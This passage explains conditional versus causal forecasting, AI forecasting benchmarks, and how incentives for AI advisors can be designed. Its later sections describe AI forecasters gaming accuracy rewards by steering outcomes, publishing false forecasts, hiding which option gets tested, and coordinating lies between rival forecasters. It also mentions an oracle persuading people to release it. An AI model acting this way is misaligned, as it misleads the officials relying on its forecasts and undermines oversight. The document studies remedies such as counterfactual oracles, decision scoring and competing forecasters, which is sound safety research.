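She can't tell whether 38% is too low or too high. Suppose the hidden factor is a strong employers' association, which half the countries have. Countries with one adopt the scheme 80% of the time and would succeed 45% of the time. The others adopt it 20% of the time and would succeed 10% of the time. Her records would again show 50 adoptions and 19 successes, but the causal answer would now be 27.5%, which is below the officials' cut-off, while the earlier answer was above it.

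If she assumes nothing about the 50 countries that didn't adopt the scheme, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded with it, so the causal answer could be anything from 19% to 69%. Records from 10,000 countries would make the 38% more precise without narrowing that range much. She needs to know what made some countries adopt the scheme, or find cases where chance decided which ones did.

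A hidden cause can also make a helpful policy look harmful. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example. Its author asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage, depending on whether the United States paused the training of the most advanced models by the end of 2026. The model put the chance at 62% with a pause and 8% without one. A policymaker might conclude that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

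The model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance. Its explanation was that Congress would pass one so quickly only after a great shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would make heavy damage more likely. FutureSearch considers the answer good but thinks it addresses the wrong question.

To see how misleading the comparison can be, suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening, and the chance of a pause is 70% after a shock and 0.1% otherwise.

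| | Chance of damage with a pause | Chance of damage without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 66% | 90% |
| No shock | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Conditional forecast | 62% | 8% |
| Causal forecast | 4.8% | 9.2% |

These figures reproduce the model's 1.5%, 62% and 8%, but the pause lowers the danger in both situations and roughly halves it overall. Almost every pause follows a shock, so the 62% mostly reflects the effect of shocks.

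### How well AI systems handle conditional questions

AI systems match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But according to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, but they wouldn't guess whether today's systems are better or worse than an average intelligent person at these questions.

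The institute had already published a related result in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which paired ordinary questions and asked language models for the chance of each combination, such as a recession together with a record high on the stock market. The best model, GPT-4o, had a quadratic score of 0.130, where lower is better. The researchers estimated a score of 0.076 for superforecasters, who never saw the paired questions, by multiplying their forecasts for the separate events. This method treats the events as unrelated, so people who considered the connections should have done even better. The result matters for conditional forecasts because they can be calculated by dividing the chance of a combination by the chance of the condition, as in 0.19 ÷ 0.5. However, GPT-4o is now an old model.

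Causal forecasts are harder to test because a country that adopts a scheme can't go back and not adopt it, whereas a simulation can be rerun without the scheme. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, used simulations in its FOCUS programme to study how well people judge what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Hundreds of people made predictions about these complex simulations.

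The Forecasting Research Institute now does the same with AI systems and Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) saved games at turn 60 and either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They gave nine models a report on the game and had them forecast what would happen, first without telling them about the change and then after telling them. On average, this information brought every model's forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game, but the gains were small, from 0.013 to 0.062 on the paper's measure.

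The researchers also checked whether the word "if" alone was changing the answers. When they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition with no content, its quadratic score hardly moved (0.165, compared with 0.169 without any condition). When the condition was the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the news, but this isn't evidence that it reacted well. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations.

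A larger study with the same title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers let the computer play eight games of Freeciv to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. This let them estimate the true chance of an event, which a single continuation could not show. They asked 24 models for a forecast, told them one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation would lose three cities, and asked again. The true answer was how often the event happened in the continuations where that fact held.

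When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. The errors were in how far the forecasts moved. On average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones, and only seven of the 24 models improved overall.

| Method | Average squared gap from the true chance | Equivalent to a constant error of |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
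| How often such events happened in the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| The event's true overall chance, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model did better than the second row. A user who told one of these models about a new development would have gained nothing on average, and would have done better by looking up how often similar events happen.

The models were also less accurate than the frequencies from other games on ordinary Freeciv questions with a true chance between 5% and 95%, so these results don't show that conditions are the models' main problem. Some of the error was unavoidable, because the true chances depended on details of the saved game that the report left out. The researchers also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so a specialised forecaster that researches each question might do much better. Neither Freeciv paper compares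 the models with people on these questions.

The November study tested models on causal questions in a separate simulation of an epidemic among 5,000 people. The models received 20 days of figures and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But without a vaccine, only seven of 24 beat textbook epidemic equations that used the same figures. A council with a decent traffic model should therefore give the advisor that model's results rather than rely on the advisor's judgment alone.

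These tests don't measure the mistake in the apprenticeship example. The question about the vaccine gives no hint of why anyone introduced it, so a model that confused conditional and causal forecasts would have little opportunity to go wrong. To catch the mistake, researchers would have to ask for both kinds of forecast about the same event. They could ask how a civilisation fares when it becomes a republic of its own accord and how it fares when somebody edits the saved game to make it one, then check whether the forecasts differ by the right amount. Freeciv makes this comparison possible, but neither paper includes it.

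Results from a game may not carry over to ministries and councils. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal questions may be similar in both. In at least one respect the models fail in both, since they underestimate the chance of high outcomes. When they gave an outcome a 25% chance of exceeding some level, it did so about 56% of the time in Freeciv, 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical records of measles in the United States, 20 weeks ahead.

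### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

FutureSearch sells two products that correspond to the second and third questions about the apprenticeship scheme. According to its guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a conditional forecast gives the outcome both with and without a condition, and users who control the condition themselves should choose a different function, a "decision forecast". A ministry that entered its own scheme as a condition would get something like the 38%.

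FutureSearch says that its decision forecasts give causal answers if four things are true:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what would make its members agree.
- The decider supplies the context, such as a full grant application.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster doesn't have to imagine what might happen in the meantime to bring it about.
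- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise a "no" this month may only mean a "yes" next month.

The method gives the company's usual AI forecaster an extra paragraph of instructions. The forecaster must imagine being in the room with the decider and forecast the outcome of each alternative separately, such as giving a charity $0, $100 or $1,000. It must count every consequence of the decision, including other people's reactions. For example, a public grant may encourage other funders to give too. The method uses no list of common causes and no averaging.

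The assumptions about time and context can help because they leave less to infer from the choice. If the minister decides on Friday and the advisor already knows there is a recession, it learns nothing more about the economy from hearing that the option was adopted. Having a single decider helps less. A grantmaker gives more money to applicants who impressed her at interview, and those applicants are also more likely to succeed. If she doesn't tell the forecaster about the interviews, it could read a large grant as a sign of a strong applicant and overstate what the money does. The instructions are meant to prevent this, but they give the forecaster no way to find out what she left out.

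FutureSearch offers little evidence that the extra paragraph turns conditional forecasts into causal ones. Its underlying forecaster has a public track record, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that this step works. The company's only support is its own impression, from reading the forecaster's reasoning, that the method works about as well as a great human adviser. It also claims to have effectively removed the danger that users mistake a correlation for an effect, but reports no test of that claim. Its benchmark can't provide one, because Epoch AI describes it as questions that have already resolved, and their outcomes are known only for the choices people made, not for the alternatives.

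FutureSearch acknowledges that it has no general solution and that its approach comes from practice, not theory. It also acknowledges that the method doesn't fix its own example of the AI pause, because Congress is not a single decision-maker and can repeal what it passes.

The city's congestion charge fails the same two conditions, since eleven councillors decide and a later council can scrap the charge. The apprenticeship scheme isn't ready for the method either, because the ministry won't decide until next year. The method best fits grantmaking, FutureSearch's main use, where one person decides soon with the application in front of her and can't easily get the money back. Even there, a funder should treat the method as a sensible but unproven way to phrase a question. FutureSearch could test it by forecasting the results of edited Freeciv games, or of grants that a funder awarded by lottery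 among equally good applicants.

### Learning from past forecasts

The same reasoning about what would happen if an option were chosen also applies to the forecast itself. A supplier may want to know what would happen if its advisor published 60% instead of 20%. The response function describes this, and the supplier could try to learn it from its records.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. They train a second model to predict each outcome from the facts of the case and the published forecast. The supplier can then feed in a different forecast and see how the predicted outcome changes.

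In general, the method fails if the advisor always gives the same forecast in the same circumstances. Suppose an advisor measures local support for a congestion charge on a scale from 0 to 1 and always publishes a probability of 0.4 times that number. Across hundreds of councils, the charge passes exactly as often as forecast. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly:

| Explanation | True chance of passing | Support of 0.5, forecast of 20% | Support of 0.5, forecast of 60% |
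|---|---|---|---|
| Only support matters | 0.4 × support | 20% | 20% |
| Both matter | 0.2 × support + 0.5 × forecast | 20% | 40% |
| Only the forecast matters | Equal to the forecast | 20% | 60% |

The advisor has always given councils with support of 0.5 a forecast of 20%, so we can't tell from the records which of the three figures in the last column is right. Neither more data of the same kind nor perfect calibration would help. In a simulation of this situation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the second model attributed everything to the forecast, and its predictions for a new advisor were worse than those of a model trained without the forecasts.

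The supplier can learn more if forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the councils' circumstances. The cleanest way to do this is to add some randomness, so that similar councils sometimes receive different figures. Even a little was enough in the simulations. But small variations show only the effects of small changes. If councils with support of 0.5 have received forecasts between 15% and 25%, the supplier still has no direct evidence about what a forecast of 60% would do. Deliberate randomness also has drawbacks. A bank that randomly changed its forecasts of default would be charging people random interest rates, and a council might reasonably object to receiving a figure that its advisor had altered on purpose.

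If a forecast affects the outcome only by influencing a later decision, some randomness in that decision is enough to estimate what would happen if an option were tried. For instance, a council could draw lots among options with similar forecasts to fill the last place on its agenda. The advisor would not have to publish anything it doesn't believe.

A cut-off offers another way to estimate a label's effect. If the advisor labels everything below 20% "unrealistic", councils with forecasts of 19% and 21% are in almost the same circumstances but receive different labels. Suppose the charge passes in 8% of councils just below the line and 18% of those just above it. The label is then probably responsible for most of the 10-point difference. This estimate applies only near the line, and a council at 5% may react quite differently. To apply it there, the supplier has to assume that the label lowers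 the pass rate by the same amount everywhere.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify another way to isolate the effect of forecasts, which works when the forecasting model is more complicated than the real relationship between circumstances and outcomes. If support has a straight-line effect on outcomes but the published forecasts curve up and down, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts. This approach requires the most of the supplier, who has to know that the real relationship is simple and that the effects of support and of the forecasts add together.

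Every version of the method also assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about. This assumption probably fails for councils, because officers in neighbouring councils talk to each other, and a city may drop its charge after hearing that another city's had a poor forecast. The experiments used census data with simulated effects, so they show that the mathematics works when the assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions hold for councils. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend making small changes to a model rather than large ones.

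None of this is possible unless somebody keeps the forecasts, and the researchers found that public datasets rarely include them. A supplier should record each figure or label exactly as the officer saw it, with the date, the facts the advisor used and what the council did next. Those records can show how forecasts affect whether charges pass, but not whether a charge that nobody adopted would have cut traffic.

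### A question to copy

A causal question has to specify more than "if we adopt it". FutureSearch makes the useful point that a donation has no single causal effect until somebody decides whether to count follow-on funding, or the donor's advice to the charity. The following wording covers most cases:

> Suppose [decider] adopts [option] on [date] and commits [money, staff and time]. Assume that you learn nothing from the choice about earlier conditions, but that other people react to it as they normally would. What is the chance that [measurable result] happens by [date]? What would the chance be if [decider] did [alternative] instead? List the conditions that affect both the choice and the result, and give a forecast for each.

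For the apprenticeship scheme, the ministry might fill it in like this:

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Option | £3,000 to a firm for each new apprentice under 25 | The advisor forecasts a cheaper or weaker scheme |
| Effort | £40 million a year and 30 staff, for three years | The advisor assumes a half-hearted attempt, and its low forecast then discourages a serious one |
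| Horizon | By 1 June 2030 | A slow success counts as a failure |
| Success | At least 60% of the first year's apprentices are in paid work, according to tax records | The ministry and the advisor have different results in mind |
| Alternative | The ministry keeps its current grants to colleges | The scheme gets credit for jobs that young people would have found anyway |

The sentence about other people's reactions is included because some effects depend on those reactions. For example, firms may sign up because the ministry's decision to adopt the scheme convinces them that the ministry is serious. An advisor told only to imagine that a lottery made the choice might leave out this benefit of adoption.

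The officials can then check which question the advisor answered. They should ask it how likely it is that the economy will already be in recession on the day of the decision, first if the ministry adopts the scheme and then if it doesn't. The scheme can't affect a recession that has already begun, so a causal forecaster should give the same figure both times. If the advisor answers 80% and 20%, it is treating adoption as evidence about the economy, and its forecast for the scheme will be close to 38%. An advisor that passes can still be misled by a condition nobody asked about, so the officials should repeat the check with others, such as whether the country has a strong employers' association.

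## Rewarding the advisor so that it gains nothing by steering

An advisor won't answer even a well-worded question honestly if a different answer earns it a better score. When a forecast influences its own outcome, even a reward for accuracy can unintentionally favour one outcome over another.

In the council's case, forecasts of 10%, 40% and 70% would each prove correct once published. Their expected quadratic scores differ, and lower is better:

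| Published forecast | If the charge fails | If the charge passes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 (90% chance) | 0.81 (10% chance) | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.16 (60% chance) | 0.36 (40% chance) | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.49 (30% chance) | 0.09 (70% chance) | 0.21 |

When an event's actual probability matches the forecast p, all of the forecast's expected error comes from the event's unpredictability. Its expected score is therefore p(1 − p), which falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

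An advisor that publishes 10% therefore has less than half the expected error of one that publishes 70%, although both are honest and perfectly calibrated. If the supplier rewards only accuracy, the advisor does best by publishing the 10% forecast, which ends the charge, even if it has no view about traffic and no wish to mislead anyone.

The reward favours outcomes that are close to certain, whether success or failure. If well-prepared charges passed 95% of the time, a forecast of 95% would have an expected score of 0.0475, and the advisor would do best by publishing that forecast. But for a new option, failure is usually easier to make certain. An officer can cause failure alone by leaving the charge off the agenda, while success requires six votes and a costing, and the charge must survive any court case.

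A scoring rule can also reward an advisor for making a disaster more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance of a run would match the forecast. But under a quadratic score, the AI would do best by publishing 100%, which would make a run about 95% likely.

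### How an advisor could come to steer

An AI system doesn't have to plan any of this. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could happen:

- The system compares several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Its supplier, or competition between suppliers, keeps the versions with the best records.
- The system learns from historical questions, which it can't influence, and then carries the pursuit of a good score into a setting where it can.
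- Developers build powerful systems by some method other than today's gradual adjustment of a model's parameters.

Selection between versions is probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose a supplier gives 100 councils a version that forecasts 10% and another 100 a version that forecasts 70%, and neither version is trying to influence anyone. The average scores will be about 0.09 and 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the supplier withdraws the second version.

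Some training methods avoid the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show, for example, that repeated retraining doesn't favour the more certain fixed points, because it treats the outcomes as given while it adjusts the forecasts. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier trains the advisor, or chooses between versions of it, by rewarding results that the advisor's own published forecasts could have changed.

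### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The 10% forecast is at least correct, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove is unusual. For a response function drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

Suppose an advisor moves its forecast slightly away from a fixed point. The forecast is now a little wrong, but the penalty is tiny because the error is squared. The move also shifts the true chance of the event. If that shift is away from 50%, the event becomes easier to predict, and for a small enough move this improves the advisor's score by more than the penalty lowers it. The advisor can't gain this way if the fixed point is exactly 50%, or if the response curve is flat at the fixed point, as the council's is at 10%.

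Even a weak response can lead to a large error. Suppose raising the forecast by ten points raises the charge's true chance by only two points, so that g(p) = 0.16 + 0.2p. The only correct forecast is then 20%.

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 0% | 16% | 0.160 |

The advisor does best by publishing 10%, about half the true figure. With the stronger response g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is still 20%, but the advisor does best by publishing 0%, which lowers the charge's true chance to 10%.

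Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, for a yes-or-no question and the quadratic score, the error is at most the steepness of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. A forecast of 10% with a steepness of 0.2 can therefore be wrong by up to eight percentage points, which matches the error in the table. They then simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random response functions. The typical gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, combining all five probabilities, was 0.10. These were toy models with straight-line responses, so that figure is only a rough guide to what to expect in practice.

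For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, provided the supplier knows a limit on how steep the response is. But such a rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near a half. They also prove that no rule can do the same for three or more outcomes, such as a full charge, a reduced charge and no charge. Even where the rule works, it favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so it wouldn't make the council's advisor neutral between 10% and 70%.

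### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One way to stop rewarding influence is to score the advisor only when it has none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions as if nobody would ever read the answers. It works as follows:

1. The advisor produces a forecast.
2. With a small probability, say 5%, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it.
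3. The rest of the time, the advisor gets no score and the system switches it off. Only then does the officer read the forecast.

Since only hidden forecasts count, the advisor earns the most reward by giving a counterfactual forecast, the chance of the event if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram of cause and effect. Nothing that happens in the world where people read the answer can affect the reward, so the advisor has no reason to influence that world. Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with a superintelligent system that uses its answers to persuade people to release it, but the method doesn't depend on how clever the advisor is.

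This reward makes the published forecast less accurate. Suppose a city reacts to forecasts as the council does, and its charge would have a 50% chance if nobody saw a forecast. The advisor forecasts 50%, the officer responds by doing all the preparation, and the true chance rises to 70%. In the original council, where the chance would have been 25% if nobody saw a forecast, the advisor gains nothing by ending the charge, but publishing the 25% figure still ends it.

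Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network was not rewarded for giving it. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts hidden from investors, but not on those they saw.

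The method also requires somebody to find out what happens when the forecast is hidden. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment in the hidden cases. If officers who don't see the forecast never put a congestion charge on the agenda, the hidden cases can show how often a charge gets adopted, but not whether it would cut traffic.

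The officer also must not ask another advisor when a forecast is hidden, because the first advisor would then be predicting what happens after she reads the second one's answer. This rule would be hard to enforce in an office where everyone has a chatbot. Hiding 5% of forecasts would also give the supplier only five scored results from a hundred councils.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides the forecast only inside the advisor's model of the world, so officers always receive it. The model then has to predict correctly how the city would behave without a forecast.

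### Giving every option some chance

The officer can avoid the choice between 10% and 70% by asking for a separate forecast for each action she might take. The advisor would then say that the charge has a 70% chance of passing if she prepares it fully and a 10% chance if she leaves it off the agenda. As Hudson points out, a forecast affects the outcome through people's reactions to it, so a forecast that specifies the reaction no longer changes what it predicts.

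But the advisor can still influence which action the officer takes. Suppose she thinks full preparation is worthwhile if it raises the charge's chance by at least 40 points. An honest advisor forecasts a rise of 60 points, so she prepares the charge, and the advisor's expected score is 0.21. If the advisor instead says that a prepared charge has only a 40% chance, she sees a rise of 30 points and doesn't prepare it, so nobody ever checks the false 40%. The advisor's expected score is then 0.09.

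The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decider always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can keep a single advisor honest, because the advisor can choose which of its forecasts will be tested.

Markets in forecasts have the same weakness. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who pays experts for improving the forecast of whether the hired developer will finish a project on time. The forecasts stand at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%, so she can earn money only if the manager hires A. She therefore pushes B's forecast below 70% by pretending that B is incompetent. The manager hires A, the worse choice, and pays her for her accuracy about A.

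The remedy, called decision scoring, is for the decider to give every option some chance of selection and divide the score of the selected option's forecast by that chance. If an option with a 5% chance is selected, its forecast's score is multiplied by 20. The low chance and the larger score cancel on average (0.05 × 20 = 1), so each forecast counts equally however unlikely its option is to be selected.

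Suppose the officer follows the forecasts 95% of the time and a lottery makes her do the opposite the other 5%. These are the advisor's expected scores, which are comparable only within a column:

| What the advisor says | Officer always follows the forecasts | Officer uses the lottery and weights the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 70% if prepared, 10% if left off (true) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 40% if prepared, 10% if left off (false) | 0.09 | 0.39 |

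Lying now makes the advisor's score worse. A false forecast still persuades the officer to leave the charge off most of the time, but when the lottery makes her prepare it, that forecast counts 20 times.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the officer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which questions he is likely to mark, they neglect the rest. He can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked, and giving more weight to the questions he is less likely to mark.

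Chen and colleagues also prove that a forecasting market can give every expert a reason to be truthful only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that will never be tried, any given report has the same expected score for both, so no payment can give each of them a reason to tell the truth about that option. There are technical exceptions with a single advisor, but Chen and colleagues doubt that these have much practical use.

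The chance of trying an option can be small, but rare trials make the scores erratic. An option with a 1% chance of being tried has its score multiplied by 100, and one with a 0.1% chance by 1,000. If the scores are payments, the amount the decider might owe grows without limit as the chance shrinks. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. Insurance wouldn't help a supplier that uses the scores for training, because it would still need a great many results before the average is informative.

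The decider must also carry out whichever option the lottery picks. She may refuse if she has just read that the option would be a disaster, and if the advisor expects her to refuse, it loses its incentive to forecast honestly. As Chen and colleagues note, she can at least set the odds after reading the forecasts, provided every option keeps some chance of being picked and she uses the same odds in the scoring.

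### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson found a way for a decider to always take the option that looks best and still give forecasters a reason to be honest. The decider asks at least two forecasters about every option and rewards each one according to its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses. If a forecaster steers the decider towards a more predictable outcome, its rivals' scores improve as much as its own, so it gains nothing.

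In the simplest version, the officer believes whichever forecast is more favourable to each option. Suppose both forecasters correctly say that a charge left off the agenda has a 10% chance, and she again wants a rise of at least 40 points. The table shows what happens when they give different figures for a fully prepared charge, which really has a 70% chance:

| Forecaster A says | Forecaster B says | What the officer does | A's expected score | B's expected score | Result |
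|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Prepares the charge | 0.21 | 0.21 | Level |
| 40% | 70% | Prepares the charge | 0.30 | 0.21 | A loses by 0.09 |
| 40% | 40% | Leaves it off | 0.09 | 0.09 | Level |
| 95% | 70% | Prepares the charge | 0.27 | 0.21 | A loses by 0.06 |

When both forecasters say 40%, they end the charge, but neither is ahead. Either could win by 0.09 if it switched to the truth, so the arrangement isn't stable. Hudson proves that in every stable outcome the officer takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and both forecasters are honest about that option. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition has that property. A supplier is therefore unlikely to get honest forecasts by accident.

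The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same facts. Without that assumption, the manager's problem with the two developers can return. If A has seen the bridge survey and B hasn't, A expects to beat B on any option that sends traffic over the bridge, so A gains when the officer chooses one. Hudson names this as the main gap in the theory.

Another limit is that the competition guarantees honesty only about the option the officer takes. Forecasts for the other options can't be wildly wrong, because a rival could then profit by getting the officer to choose one of them, but smaller errors can persist. To get honest forecasts for more options, the officer has to sometimes choose by lottery. Unlike the lottery in decision scoring, this one only has to include options she would be willing to risk if she knew the truth about them, so she never has to take a chance on a terrible one.

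The officer may also be reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecast. With two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead, as long as her preferences follow a standard consistency rule. With three or more, averaging works only if forecasters can work together to correct the others, or if she occasionally leaves one out at random.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Models without a competitor steered the simulated decider towards predictable actions, which made their forecasts more accurate for the actions it took. Their forecasts across all eight actions became less accurate, and the decider's results soon stopped improving. With competition, both the forecasts and the decider's results kept improving.

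Without competition, the errors also reinforced themselves. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more reward it gained by making sure that nobody took that action, so the forecast never improved. Forecasts for the 100 options that councils never tried also went uncorrected, but here the reward encourages the advisor to keep the action from being tried.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training a model to compete against a slightly different version of itself reduced the steering faster and further than training it where its forecasts couldn't affect the choice. The results held under several changes to the set-up. Still, the simulation had eight actions and no real data, and Hudson says the method needs testing in more complex environments.

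### What each design leaves unsolved

| Design | What it needs | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring hidden forecasts | Cases where nobody reads a forecast, and a way to observe their outcomes | Published forecasts are wrong whenever they influence the outcome | An accurate counterfactual forecast can still end an option |
| Decision scoring | A lottery that includes every option, with known odds | Some bad choices, and erratic scores | Options that nobody would accept from a lottery |
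| Competing forecasters | At least two forecasters with the same information | More forecasts for each decision | Small errors about untried options, and forecasters that coordinate |

No council would agree to build a tram line if a lottery picked it, even at odds of one in a thousand, so decision scoring can't keep an advisor honest about whether the line would cut traffic. Competing forecasters have no strong reason to be accurate about it either, unless the council might choose to build it. The council could partly fix this by drawing lots at an earlier stage, for which measure gets a proper costing or a place on the agenda, and scoring forecasts of the costing's result or the committee's vote. That would test the advisor's forecasts of the tram line's cost and support, but not of its effect on traffic.

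Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for research funding. The funder pays for the project the AI recommends and another picked at random, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. This gives the funder a comparison without giving up the recommended project.

The main worry with competing forecasters is that they might coordinate. If both say 40%, they tie, just as they would if both were honest. Each one's only incentive to be honest is that it would then beat the other by 0.09. Two copies of the same model might reason alike and both keep lying. Their supplier might prefer this, because its published record would show a better average score, 0.09 instead of 0.21. The council should therefore get its forecasters from different suppliers, although similar models will still share many mistakes.

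Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more extreme warning about using several AI systems at once. Each could supply half of a message that is dangerous only when the halves are combined. They propose settling one system's reward before consulting the next. A council could seldom do this, because the result of a traffic measure may take years to arrive.

All three designs also depend on describing the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes. The forecaster can still influence what she orders, for instance by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal, so that she picks something cheap. This is another reason for a council to specify the money and staff in its question, as the ministry did for the apprenticeship scheme.

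### Letting the advisor steer openly

Some researchers think stopping an advisor from steering is the wrong goal. Perdomo argues that a good forecaster should shape what happens, because a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still leave people with a bad outcome. Many institutions already use forecasts to change outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note, for example, that some schools forecast which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help so that more of them do.

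A reward for accuracy alone doesn't favour good outcomes, but Perdomo notes that designers can build the outcome they want into the measure they train on. For the congestion charge, they could take the expected quadratic score and subtract a bonus, w, times the chance that the charge passes. Lower is still better:

- Publishing 10% gives 0.09 − 0.1w.
- Publishing 70% gives 0.21 − 0.7w.

The advisor does better by forecasting 70% whenever w is above 0.2. In the council's case that forecast is also true, so the city gets its charge without the advisor misleading anyone.

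This depends on the shape of the response. If g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 20%. Once w is above 0.6, the advisor does best by publishing 100%, although the true chance is then 60%. Officers who learned that it exaggerated would discount its figures, and it would lose influence. A safer design would let the advisor choose only among forecasts that would be correct once published, and use the bonus to decide between them. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this design, but it works only if one of those forecasts leads to a good outcome. The supplier would also have to know how councils react to figures it has never published.

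The harder problem is that somebody has to choose w. A clean-air campaigner would make it positive and a shopkeeper might make it negative, so the advisor would publish a forecast of 70% for the campaigner and 10% for the shopkeeper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with power for this reason. A digital platform that can steer its users can shift what they consume to suit its own aims.

Chen and colleagues show how open steering can work when the goal is easy to measure. A company choosing between solar and wind energy could offer one expert a share of the profit and ask which to build. The expert then shares the company's interest in profit, so the company can follow the recommendation every time, without a lottery. But the method works with only one expert, and it needs a reward that ranks outcomes the same way the decision-maker does. A council has no single measure like profit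 that combines cleaner air, shop revenue and bus fares.

Open steering therefore makes most sense where people already agree on the outcome, as they do about pupils graduating. It also makes sense for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when people ask an AI about future risks, they want its predictions to help prevent the predicted harm. Councillors disagree about the congestion charge, so an advisor can instead tell them that it has a 70% chance of passing if they prepare it and a 10% chance if they don't, and leave them to decide whether they want it to pass.

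## Testing whether an advisor has narrowed the choice

Even an advisor with no incentive to steer a council can leave it considering fewer options than it otherwise would. To test whether this has happened, an auditor has to compare the options people discuss after seeing the forecasts with those they would have discussed without them. A short list of options is not enough evidence by itself, since the transport committee would have cut forty measures to three without any advisor.

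The auditor should examine the list of options as well as the final decision, because the decision isn't a reliable guide either. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher after her society has removed most other occupations from her list, including civil engineering, which she preferred. Foster argues that the flawed process may matter even if Jill would have chosen teaching anyway.

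### Counting options or valuing flexibility

The easiest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that anyone who accepts three plausible rules about freedom of choice has to use it:

- Any two lists with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- A list of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two lists doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

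They themselves call counting a "naive principle". It gives a list of three kinds of bus lane the same score as a list with a bus lane, a congestion charge and a car-free weekday. Foster traces the problem to the first rule, which treats all options as interchangeable. If we keep that rule and relax the other two, the only measures left are counting, counting up to some limit, and treating all lists as equal.

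An auditor can partly fix this by counting families of measures, so that three kinds of bus lane count as one. But somebody has to decide which measures belong to the same family.

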